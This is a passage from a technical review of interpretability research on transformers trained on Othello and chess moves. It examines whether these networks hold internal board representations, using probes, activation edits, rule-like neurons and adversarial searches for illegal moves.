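3. Shift the activations slightly in the direction that reduces L, using x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the size of the step. Repeat this several times.
4. Feed the changed activations to the next layer, and edit its output in the same way. Continue up to the last layer.
5. Compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

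The repetition in step 4 is necessary because the network partly undoes a single edit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but the probe on the next layer's output again gave the original colour. The change persisted after they made further edits at later layers.

A simple explanation for this reversal is that the edit changes only the activations for the latest move, while those for earlier moves still contain the original game. The next layer combines the two and can recover the old colour. An edit that produces a possible board also contradicts the recorded moves, so the reversal is not evidence that the network checks for impossible boards and repairs them. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They mention two possible explanations: leftover information from earlier layers, and a general tendency of networks to compensate for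 such changes.

Li and colleagues got the best results when they edited five layers, starting at the fourth. Earlier layers do not yet represent the board reliably. If the edits start too late, the probes decode the new board, but the network has too few layers left to compute the legal moves.

The paper scores an edit by comparing the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's top predictions. Each illegal move among those predictions counts as an error, and so does each legal move missing from them. With D4 black, the legal moves are C2, C3, C5, C6, D2 and D6. A network unaffected by the edit would still rank C2 to C6 highest, so its top six predictions would be those five squares, including the now illegal C4, and one other. It would score two errors if the sixth square was D2 or D6, and four otherwise.

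| Edit | Study | Mean errors without the edit | Mean errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour, by simple addition | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, by simple addition | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
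| Same kind of edit, after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Each row covers 1,000 cases. In this scoring method, each illegal move predicted takes the place of a legal one, so any case with an error has at least two. A mean of 0.12 therefore implies that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves, and a mean of 0.06 implies at least 97%.

Nanda and colleagues use a much simpler edit. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they add a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. The success of this method makes it more credible that the network uses the probe's directions, since a complicated search through the activations could produce the desired output by a route the network doesn't normally use. The low error rate after move 30 shows that the internal board still influences predictions late in the game, when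 the network may have simpler ways to find legal moves.

Lee and colleagues edited boards with their structured probe and got almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. But they tuned the strength of the edits separately for each test case, which makes low error counts easier to reach.

Edits can also show which squares matter for a particular prediction. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the random-game network, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. If a move captured discs along two lines, breaking one line had little effect, which is correct, since the other line still made the move legal. In the expert-game network, many other squares mattered too, probably because choosing a good move depends on more of the board than choosing a legal one.

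An edit meant for D4 could also disturb other squares, because the same 512 numbers encode all 64. Li and colleagues tried penalising changes to the other squares, but this did not clearly help. Mean errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with different penalties, compared with 0.22 without one. These scores depend only on predicted moves, so they would not reflect a disturbance that left the legal moves unchanged.

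### Boards that no game can reach

The result for unreachable boards is the most informative because recall of training games cannot explain it. The network must be applying something it learned from ordinary boards to new arrangements of discs, and it does so at least as accurately as on reachable boards.

The same result shows that the network doesn't depend on the board being possible. It can predict legal moves without checking this, because whether a move is legal depends only on the squares in line with it. Training doesn't reward such a check either, because every board in the training games is possible.

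The lack of a check on whether the board is possible doesn't count against a world model, because an ordinary Othello program that stores the board as a grid would also list the legal moves for any arrangement of discs. But a collection of local rules would pass the test too. The experiment also covers only the next prediction, so we don't know whether the network would correctly update an impossible board over several more moves.

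Experiments with changed rules suggest that success on unreachable boards depends on what the training games reveal. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) confirms that under the standard rules, every editing method tested works equally well on reachable and unreachable boards. The paper also tests two simplified versions of the game, and the network is harder to edit in both. In one version, an adjacency rule determines where players may place discs. Only the method that uses a learned map from boards to activations still works there, and its success score is lower on unreachable boards (0.61) than on reachable ones (0.78).

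In the other variant, discs never change colour. When this is combined with the adjacency rule, a single probe can still read the board at every step, but edits based on the probe fail. Edits that use the map from boards to activations can change single discs, with a score of 0.86, but only if the researchers fit the map to one move number. These edits work even though no game could reach the resulting boards, so unreachability alone cannot explain why the other edits fail.

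If discs never change colour but the standard placement rule still applies, each square holds the same colour in every game where it is filled, so the training games never show how a disc of the other colour there would affect play. In ordinary Othello, captures put both colours on the same squares in many combinations. The network has therefore seen most parts of an unreachable board, though never the whole board. This may be why it handles such boards so well.

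The network's representation of the board also seems partly independent of the rules for moving. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on more than one set of Othello-like rules. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in another almost as well as that game's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. However, Chawla et al. edited every layer, which they acknowledge may be a stronger intervention than necessary.

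Although Othello-GPT predicts moves for impossible boards, its activations contain information about illegal moves in the game record. Cao and colleagues inserted such moves and found that linear probes could distinguish them from legal ones and identify which rule they broke. After an illegal move, the activations also tended to change less than usual from one move to the next, which gave a weak signal that required no trained probe. A detector based on this difference scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

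This is compatible with the editing results, because predicting the next move requires the network to compute which moves are legal, but not whether the board could arise in play. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the signals of rule-breaking affect the network's predictions.

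## Othello: how the model computes the board

Editing the model's internal representation of the board shows that the later layers use it, but not how the earlier layers compute it. To learn that, researchers have to study the individual steps of the computation.

Othello-GPT's main parts are attention heads and neurons, with eight heads and 2,048 neurons in each layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier moves. A neuron combines the activations for the current move into one value and, if that value is high enough, adds a fixed pattern to them. Most studies number the layers from 0 to 7.

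### A rule that is usually right

The model needs no heuristics to find the occupied squares, because they follow directly from the move list. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the latest move marks its own square as filled, and attention heads in layer 0 pass on the same information about earlier moves.

The rule about A4, B4 and C4 quoted earlier concerns the colours of the discs, which are harder to compute. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note from the same student project, traces it to a single neuron in layer 1. The squares A4, B4, C4 and D4 run in a line from the edge of the board. If a player with a disc on D4 plays A4 and captures the discs on B4 and C4, all three squares from A4 to C4 belong to that player, so they are "theirs" from the point of view of the opponent, who moves next. The neuron pushes these three squares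 towards "theirs" whenever A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are occupied. Its activation doesn't depend on the colours of the discs, so it can do this even when the move captured discs only along a different line.

The note checks the rule in 50 games. In 37 of them, B4 and C4 belonged to the player of A4 after the move. In six, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron correctly did not fire. In the remaining seven, the neuron fired although both squares were occupied and at least one belonged to the other player. It was wrong in 7 of the 44 games in which it fired. The decoded colours were still right every time, though in six cases only at layer 3 or 4.

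A single neuron explains little by itself. The note analyses one change in detail, where C4 goes from undecided to "theirs" between layers 0 and 1, and the neuron's rule accounts for 20% to 25% of that change. The students also could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside such rules.

The students also found that the decoded probability that a square is "theirs" often rises and falls several times between layers 0 and 4, and settles only around layer 5. Rules that contradict one another would produce this pattern, but so would any method that starts with a rough board and improves it. The students read every layer with probes trained on layer 6, so some of the fluctuation may only mean that earlier layers store the board along slightly different directions.

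### From the board to the legal moves

The students found a different kind of rule in the later layers. For example, a move to G1 is legal if square F1 holds an opposing disc and square E1 holds one of the player's own. They counted 1,036 such patterns and looked for neurons that respond to one or more patterns for the same move. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons matched their patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised this to 90.6%.

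The true coverage is probably higher. A direct count gives 1,036 patterns for all 64 squares, but 76 of these belong to the four central squares, where nobody can play. Of the 960 patterns that can make a move legal, the neurons cover about 81% at the strict threshold and 98% at the looser one.

These pattern rules are local, but each one is always right, so they aren't heuristics. Together, the 960 patterns are Othello's placement rule written out square by square. The students called the whole network a "bag of heuristics", but that phrase fits the A4 rule much better than it fits these neurons. It also fits another group of neurons they found, whose activity depends mainly on the move number. Corners and edges are more likely to be legal late in the game, so the move number helps predict legal moves without any knowledge of the board.

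The students silenced the pattern neurons to test whether they affect the model's predictions. In layers 3 to 6, the effect was small but specific: silencing them lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by only 0.03%. In layer 7, silencing them raised the probability of the matching move by 15%, so these neurons normally lower it. They may help even out the predictions, since every legal move is equally likely in the random training games.

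Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the team replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

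In a finer test, Singh and colleagues silenced only the neurons that respond to one chosen pattern, then compared positions where this pattern makes a move legal with positions where a different pattern does. Outside the central 4×4 area, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second, so the neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But in the remaining 66% of the first group, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways to predict it.

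The trees take the true board as input, so their success in layer 5 helps explain how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, but does little to explain how it computed the board.

The share of the network that seems to follow rules also depends on which rules researchers try. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied a smaller network for 6×6 Othello. Instead of examining single neurons, Zhang used sparse dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Simple rules matched 58.1% of the features almost perfectly in the first layer but only 1.8% in the last, whereas Singh and colleagues found their most rule-like neurons late in the network. The results differ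 partly because Zhang required a much closer match and also considered properties of the move history, which suit the first layer. None of Zhang's candidate descriptions was adequate for 13% to 20% of the features.

### Was a neater method available?

In the discussion of the students' results, one commenter replied that the network may be unable to run a neat algorithm. A person who follows a game updates the board after each move and starts from that board for the next one. A transformer can't do this, because each layer can read only what the layers below it have computed for earlier moves. If layer 5 finishes the board after move 29, the same layer can't use that board to compute the one after move 30. The network has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so there aren't enough layers to update the board one move at a time. Whatever the network reuses from earlier moves therefore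 has to be unfinished, and one natural way for a board to be unfinished is to be only probably right.

This argument rules out replaying the game one move at a time, but another algorithm could still be exact. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studies finite-state machines, which move between a fixed set of states as they read a sequence. It proves that a few parallel layers can often replace the long series of steps exactly. Othello is a finite-state machine, but it has so many states that the proof doesn't guarantee an exact shortcut would fit in a network of this size. In the paper's experiments, the shortcuts that transformers learned were nearly perfect on data from the training distribution but unreliable outside it. The architecture's limits may therefore explain why the network doesn't replay the game, but they don't show that the method it uses instead is reliable.

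A second comment pointed out that any algorithm looks like many local checks when it runs in parallel. An ordinary program finds legal moves with a few nested loops, but the processor runs those loops as a series of small comparisons. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules.

That can be tested in Othello, where captures work the same way everywhere. The students report that the A4 rule does not hold when shifted to other parts of the board, which is evidence against a short description. A fairer test would use rotations and reflections, which preserve each square's distance to the edge. These map A4 onto seven other squares, and a network with a compact method should have a similar rule for each.

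In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Maar tested capture rules that each specified a square, a direction and the number of discs to flip. Maar matched neurons to the rules, then silenced all the neurons in a layer except those whose rule applied to the current move. This reproduced the network's flips no better than silencing every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active. Maar calls the result mild evidence against readable rules in single neurons, and warns that it covers only one set of rules and could reflect a programming error. The result is equally strong evidence against a simple parallel algorithm built from the same rules.

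Maar had more success with attention. Nanda and colleagues had found heads that attend only to one player's moves, and had decoded which discs each move flips. They remarked that one might expect the network to compute the board by applying these flips in sequence. Maar proposes a limited version of this, in which heads copy each square's colour from the partly computed boards of earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. In one example, the board at position 18 had the wrong colour for D3, but information from position 16, where D3 had flipped, corrected it at position 19.

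This account was 82% accurate overall in predicting the colours that the attention layers wrote for occupied squares, and up to 97% accurate for some combinations of layer, move and square. Maar calls it a rough approximation. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mechanism in one example position, where attention heads combined an earlier board with the latest update.

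If later moves build on earlier boards, training should shape those boards partly for later use. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) makes a comparison with a "myopic" network, in which training adjusts the activations at each move only to predict the next one. Probes found a much weaker board in this network. However, the network also trained less stably and predicted less well, so poor training in general could explain the weak board. The paper calls for more experiments.

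The evidence best fits a rough board that each layer improves, partly by copying from earlier moves and partly by applying local rules that are sometimes wrong. I would not call this "mere heuristics", although the network doesn't follow the game as a player would either.

### Detecting illegal moves and preventing them

Cao and colleagues' experiments with illegal moves bear on whether the network has learned the rules themselves. They compared legal and illegal moves at the same point in the same game, so differences in the earlier moves could not explain the results. A linear probe told the two apart 89% of the time. Its AUROC, the probability that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one, was 0.94. A probe that also had to identify the broken rule was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

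The second probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, even though this violation is the easiest to define, since the same move appears twice in the list. This is probably because legal games never repeat a move, so nothing in training pushed the network to represent repetition clearly.

The detector that flags unusually small changes in the activations had an overall AUROC of about 0.68. It did better on moves that capture nothing (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60). It may partly be measuring how much of the board changes, because a move without captures flips no discs. Applying it to the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall AUROC to 0.75. At its best threshold on the raw activations, the detector flagged 66% of illegal moves but also 32% of legal ones. If one move in a hundred were illegal, about 98% of the moves it flagged would be legal.

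Even perfect detection of illegal moves would not show that the network enforces the rules. The probes read the activations after the illegal move has been added to the sequence, too late to prevent it. The signal could also be a by-product, since a move the network had given almost no probability may affect the activations in ways that no later computation uses.

The network usually enforces the rules of Othello when it generates moves. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 contained no illegal moves. At 58 generated moves per game, that is roughly one illegal move in 500.

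### One board under two sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, each mixed network learned two games at once, which makes it easier to distinguish what belongs to the board from what belongs to the rules. One pair was ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost discs of a captured line change colour. Many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards.

The network stored both boards along nearly the same directions. The directions differed mainly for squares on which the two games tend to disagree. In the last layer, the chance of disagreement on a square explained 95% of the variation in how far its directions differed. A small group of components around the fourth and fifth layers carried information about which game was in progress. The researchers steered this group while the moves played so far still fitted both games, and this changed how the network divided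 its probability between moves legal in only one of them. Steering one way raised ordinary Othello's share from 48% to 68%, and steering the other way lowered it to 1%.

Silencing the same group slightly lowered the total probability of legal moves, from 99.9% to 96.4%, but raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. So average accuracy can hide a mechanism that matters only for a few inputs.

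In another pairing, the second game was ordinary Othello with every move renamed. A single rotation of the activations made the two games' board representations match almost exactly. When this rotation was applied at any layer but the last, the network could continue an ordinary game correctly in the renamed vocabulary. The network therefore seems to use the same intermediate steps for both vocabularies, as well as the same representation of the finished board.

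What a network represents is a separate question from how it computes that representation. Two programs could store the board in the same 64 cells, one by replaying every move and the other by weighing up clues, and editing the filled cells would not reveal which program had filled them. Tests of whether the decoded board changes correctly don't distinguish the programs either. In each of 1,000 positions, Cao and colleagues compared two legal moves, only one of which flipped a particular disc. The decoded colour of that disc followed the rule by a wide margin, as it would with either program. Similarly, the A4 neuron's misfires are not evidence that the network lacks a board, because the later layers receive the corrected colours.

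### What each view predicts for rare boards

Nearly every board in the middle of a random game is new to the network, so testing it on new boards does little to show whether it uses local rules or a general procedure. Both should handle a new board well if its parts are familiar. We should expect different results from them when the parts are rare or when the network has to follow a long chain of captures.

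| Question | Many local rules | One general procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Where do errors cluster? | Around arrangements of discs that were rare in training | Where a colour depends on more successive captures than the layers can follow |
| What does a wrong board look like? | A few wrong squares that no game could produce together | An early mistake with its consequences worked out, often a reachable board |
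| Does accuracy change if the whole game is mirrored? | It can, because each place has its own rules | No |

The existing evidence is mixed. Maar found that the board decoded from each layer is very accurate up to some point in the game and then deteriorates, which suggests that the network runs out of layers. That agrees with the trouble Nanda and colleagues had reading complete boards late in games. The A4 rule supports a different explanation, since its mistakes depend on a particular local arrangement. None of these studies sorted the wrong boards into possible and impossible ones or compared games with their mirror images.

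*MetaOthello* shows that the board a network computes can also depend on its training data. In one variant, captured discs disappear and players may place a disc next to any of their own. Of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. On move lists legal in both games, probes in the fifth layer read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%, even though the network plays typical games of the variant almost perfectly. Steering the second layer towards the variant raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77%, so the network could compute more of that board than it normally did.

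The prediction is still reasonable, because those moves are much more likely to come from ordinary Othello. But a network that computes the board accurately on typical games may not do so on every sequence the rules allow. Cao and colleagues cite a more damaging case from earlier work by Vafa and others, in which an Othello network trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games after researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have this weakness.

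## Chess: correct decoded boards and illegal moves

Whether an Othello move is legal depends only on the squares in line with it. In chess it can depend on almost the whole board, because players may not leave their own king under attack. A network could therefore represent every square correctly and still output an illegal move because it failed to account for one attacking piece.

### Locating the pieces

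Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested a chess network without probes. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games in a notation that writes each move as a starting square and an ending square, such as f1b5. A researcher can therefore give the network only the starting square of a move and see which ending square it predicts. For example, after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White's bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network is given "f1" next and predicts g1, it has not treated the piece as a bishop. If it predicts g2, it has failed to account for the white pawn there.

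In positions 51 to 100 moves into a game, the network's top prediction of a destination square was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that moved next in the real game, and 91.9% for other movable pieces. It was worse at listing every legal square. When the researchers checked as many of its top predictions as the piece had legal squares (five predictions for five squares, for instance), about 86% were legal. They expected this drop because human games contain sensible moves, not just any legal ones.

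The training data for another version of the network occasionally included the type of the moving piece, so the researchers could prompt the network for the location of a knight or a bishop. It gave a correct square every time for the type of piece that moved next and 99.6% of the time for other types. The researchers scored each answer separately, so the answers did not have to fit together on one board.

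In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, then decoded whole boards from their activations. The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes got 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% for probes on untrained networks.

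As with the Othello probes of the same accuracy, anywhere from 74% to 99.6% of the decoded boards could be entirely right. Karvonen's scores for each kind of piece give a rough idea of whether the boards satisfy one joint constraint, that each player has exactly one king. The F1 score for the opponent's king was 0.983. This could mean that every decoded board had exactly one such king, but on the wrong square in about 1.7% of boards. It could also mean that some boards had no such king or more than one, which no legal game can produce. The scores do not distinguish these cases.

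### Removing a piece from the decoded board

To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen edited it in 5,000 positions. Each edit removed the piece the network was about to move by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece and square from the activations, while the game record stayed the same. Karvonen then sampled five moves per position. With the edit, 92.0% of the moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5% without it.

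An edit that only discouraged the network from moving the deleted piece could produce much of this gain, because most other moves stay legal when a piece disappears. Comparing the altered board with the real one gives better evidence. The edited network's moves were legal on the altered board 92.0% of the time but on the real board only 85.4% of the time, so at least 6.6% of them were legal only because the piece was gone. In one of Karvonen's examples, removing a pawn from c2 lets a queen on d3 move there, which discouraging pawn moves would not do.

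The edits also had side effects. After an edit removed the pawn on c2, the probes detected the other pawns less clearly. When Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each move, at least one produced a legal move about 98% of the time, so part of the remaining error came from using a single strength for every position.

### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

High rates of legal moves in ordinary games do not show how a network behaves in unusual ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set a stricter standard. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a sequence s, and let m(s) be the move the network chooses. The network is sound if

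m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every legal sequence s that has a legal continuation. A sound network never chooses an illegal move, but it may ignore many legal ones. Balogh and Jelasity do not ask it to capture every legal move, because theoretical results show that no method can learn the exact set of valid sequences from examples alone, even for fairly simple formal languages.

A single illegal reply to a legal sequence disproves soundness. To find one, the researchers built an opponent that plays White. On each turn, it checks every legal move for the highest probability that the network would then give to any illegal reply, and plays the move for which that probability is greatest.

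The study tested 24 networks, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random games, two contained human games, and one contained games by the chess engine Stockfish. One method was ordinary next-item prediction. Another trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal options. The other two were versions of these in which a linear board probe was trained together with the network.

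On unseen games, the networks trained on the three largest sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time, but none of the 24 networks was sound. Against the networks trained on 10 million random games, the search succeeded in 97% to 99% of the 1,000 games it played. Against the network trained on 16 million Lichess games with ordinary prediction, it succeeded in about 38%. That network normally made legal moves 99.85% of the time, so if its errors were independent, only about 10% of games of average length would contain an illegal move.

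The lower figure for the Lichess network depended on familiar openings. Each test game began with ten moves from the training data, and a network that imitates human players tends to keep the game in familiar territory. When the researchers began with random legal moves instead, the search succeeded more often:

| Opening | Search for illegal replies | Opponent that moves at random |
|---|---|---|
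| 10 moves from a training game | about 38% | 11% |
| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 49.5% |

Random openings also make chess networks play badly, probably in part because the networks imitate weak players. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the larger network's score against a weak setting of Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. A probe for player skill classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players, and shifting the activations towards high skill raised the score to 43.2%. Imitation cannot explain the illegal moves, because weak players' recorded games also contain only legal moves.

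Balogh and Jelasity counted the search as successful when the network predicted either an illegal move or the end of a game that was not over. False endings made up about half the successes against the network trained with ordinary prediction on 10 million random games. They are clear errors there, because the random games ended only when the rules required it. They are less clearly errors for the Lichess network, because 70% of its training games ended early, mostly by resignation or agreement. When White simply played the legal move to which this network gave the highest probability, 28.7% of games counted as failures, but only 3.0% of games ended in an illegal move. Illegal moves accounted for most successes in nearly all other cases.

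Long games caused failures too. The training games had at most 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and many networks trained to predict all legal options became unreliable soon after that point. A network that applied the rules to a board should not fail at a particular move number. The failures may reflect a limit of the architecture as much as a missing board, because these networks learn a separate set of numbers for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the numbers for later places. The researchers repeated the experiment with 24 networks that used a different design, LLaMA. Some of these continued to play legally past move 150, but none was sound either.

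### Comparing the illegal move with the decoded board

A network may make an illegal move because it has the wrong board, or because it has the right board but misapplies the rules. Suppose a white rook on e1 attacks the black king on e8 along an open column, and the network replies with the pawn move a7a6, which is illegal because it leaves the king under attack. If the decoded board wrongly has a black pawn on e7, blocking the rook, then a7a6 is legal on that board and the decoding error explains the move. If the decoded board is correct, the move must have another explanation. Harding's criteria suggest essentially this test of misrepresentation.

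Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the illegal moves that networks made against an adversarial opponent were legal on the decoded board. To confuse the board probe, this opponent always chose the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board worst. The table shows how many of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board for networks trained with ordinary prediction, with and without joint training of the probe. It also gives the probe's accuracy on ordinary test games.

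| Training games | Squares correct | Illegal moves legal on decoded board | Squares correct, joint training | Illegal moves legal on decoded board, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2% | 39% | 98.3% | 37% |
| 2 million random | 91.8% | 28% | 99.96% | 11% |
| 10 million random | 95.5% | 14% | 100.0% | 5% |
| 500,000 human | 90.1% | 31% | 98.8% | 26% |
| 8 million engine | 96.4% | 18% | 99.99% | 3% |
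| 16 million human | 97.0% | 19% | 100.0% | 2% |

The paper's caption and main text describe these percentages in opposite ways. The table here follows the caption because only that reading fits the paper's conclusion.

Errors in the decoded board could explain roughly a third of the illegal moves when the training set was small, but few of them when it was large. When a network trained on a large set made an illegal move, its activations usually contained enough information to rule that move out.

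The low percentages are weaker evidence of a link between board and move than they seem. An illegal move is always illegal on the true board, so a very accurate probe will produce a figure close to zero whether or not the network uses the board. As with consistency rates, the informative cases are those where the decoded board is wrong, and these need to be compared with boards that have the same number of random errors. The study does not separate these cases.

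The kinds of illegal move suggest that the networks often misapply the rules. Two kinds of error were among the most common in every network. In one, the network chose a piece that had no legal move, for instance because it was blocked or could not stop an attack on the king. The other was a mixed group that included jumping over pieces and moving a king next to the opposing king. Networks trained on random games had most trouble with king moves, whose legality depends on every opposing piece that might attack the new square. These errors indicate a wrong board less clearly than attempts to move from an empty square or to move an opponent's piece would, but Balogh and Jelasity caution that a wrong board could also produce them.

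They also compared the legal moves on the true board, the legal moves on the decoded board, and the moves to which the network gave at least 1% probability. The decoded board's legal moves matched the true board's more closely than the network's moves did. This comparison is hard to interpret for networks trained on human games, because a legal move may get less than 1% for being bad. Comparing the legal moves on the decoded and true boards is more useful, because an error that changes many legal moves counts for more than one that changes none. Walker and Lyons describe a 2025 benchmark that scores language models' predicted positions in the same way.

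### What a probe on the last layer can show

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in the predictions of most of their networks. One reason is that the opponent that confused the probe was poor at causing illegal moves. After 60 random opening moves, it succeeded against the Lichess network 24.5% of the time, about half as often as an opponent that moved at random. Another is that joint training made the decoded boards almost perfect but barely affected how often the networks moved legally. For the Lichess network, the rate of legal moves went from 99.85% to 99.83%.

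The remaining reason is that the gradients for move prediction and board decoding were almost perpendicular in every network. For each position, the researchers calculated which small change to the last layer's activations would most improve the move prediction, and which would most improve the decoded board. The two directions should be similar if both tasks used the same information in the same way, but their average cosine similarity was between 0 and 0.034, where 1 would mean identical directions.

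All this evidence comes from the last layer, where we should expect the board to have little influence even in a network that depends on it. After the last layer, the network only computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible output. A weighted sum of the contents of squares cannot determine which moves are legal, because a rook's move, for example, requires every square between the rook and its destination to be empty. If the network uses the board to find legal moves, it must do so in earlier layers. The board information that remains in the last layer can then be accurate without affecting the output.

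In Karvonen's experiments, the effect of an edit depended on the layer. When Karvonen removed pieces by editing only one layer of the eight-layer network, the success rates from the first layer to the last were 8%, 23%, 48%, 73%, 86%, 77%, 57% and 43%. Without any edit, 41% of moves were legal on the altered board. Editing the last layer therefore had almost no effect, even though editing the fifth clearly changed the network's moves. Similarly, the last-layer rotation in *MetaOthello* could only relabel the network's output, because the computation that produced it had already happened. The rotation also became less successful as the game went on.

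The gradients are weak evidence for another reason. Random directions in the 768-dimensional activation space are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.036, but two related tasks can also have nearly perpendicular gradients. The board gradient reflects errors on all 64 squares, most of which have no bearing on the next move, while the gradient for ordinary move prediction mostly reflects which of several legal moves the player chose.

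The choice of labels may also have weakened the probes. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black, whereas Karvonen used "mine" and "yours". In Othello, linear probes failed with fixed colours but were nearly perfect with "mine" and "yours". The chess probes did far better with fixed colours than the Othello probes had, but they may still have missed the form in which the network stores the board.

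The evidence clearly shows that the network makes illegal moves and that an accurate decoded board does not guarantee a legal one. The failure of joint training is also informative, since anyone hoping to make a network follow the rules might try it. But the added probe rewarded the network for representing the board in the last layer, which was too late to compute legal moves from it. A better test of the causal claim would decode the board from the middle layers whenever the network makes an illegal move, correct any errors there, and check whether the move becomes legal.

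### How precisely researchers can edit a chess board

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested such edits on a much larger scale. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million Lichess games, and it made legal moves 99.9% of the time. Most of its errors came just after a pawn promotion, which is rare in the training data. Linear probes decoded 78% of squares correctly from the input layer alone and 95% at best, in the sixth to eighth layers.

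Like Karvonen, they removed the piece that the network was about to move, then measured how much of its probability went to moves legal on the altered board. Over almost 500,000 edits, the average was 88.8%, compared with 41.0% without an edit. The abstract calls this an 88% success rate, but it is an average probability, not the share of edits that worked.

General disruption probably doesn't explain the effect of the probe's edit, because a random change of the same size left the network's top prediction the same 98.75% of the time, whereas the probe's edit left it the same only 0.05% of the time. Adding the activations from six inputs later in the same game worked badly, with only 62% of the probability going to moves legal on the later board and 55% to moves legal on the current one. The addition may have mixed the later board into the current one without replacing it.

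In one example, the researchers changed four squares together. After e2e4 d7d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the black pawn on d5. The edit put that pawn back on d7 and moved the one on e7 to e5, where it blocks White's pawn. This produces the board after e2e4 e7e5, which is both well formed and reachable. The network then gave 76% to moving the pawn on d2 and almost nothing to the blocked pawn. This is a single case, but it shows that several changes can work together as one position.

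The success of an edit depends heavily on how researchers construct it. Davis and colleagues also derived edits from sparse autoencoders, and these left about 41% of the probability on legal moves, hardly better than no edit. An earlier study of a chess transformer, *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025), found that the output stops making sense unless the strength of an edit decreases exponentially as the input gets longer. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use its board representation, because the edit's direction, layer or strength may have been wrong.

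Davis and colleagues also found that different move sequences leading to the same position produced much more similar activations than randomly chosen sequences did, and that the difference grew in deeper layers. They conclude that the network represents the position independently of how the game reached it. However, sequences that lead to the same position usually share many moves, so a network that summarised only the move list might show a similar pattern. A stricter test would compare them with sequences that share as many moves but lead to different positions.

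### Recognising impossible positions

A network can also contain information about whether a board is possible without acting on that information. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied this in tic-tac-toe by using reinforcement learning to train small general-purpose language models to choose moves from boards given as text. The training included no unreachable boards. Probes at every layer examined separated these boards perfectly from reachable ones, yet the models answered both kinds with ordinary legal moves.

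Nagar and Tan take this as evidence that behaviour does not use everything in the representation. That is true here, but as with Othello-GPT's moves on unreachable boards, the model's behaviour is not a failure to follow the rules, because the task was only to choose a move. Separating reachable from unreachable boards perfectly also does not require much knowledge of the game. Many unreachable tic-tac-toe boards have too many marks for one player, which is visible in the text, and the probes worked equally well on the model before its tic-tac-toe training.

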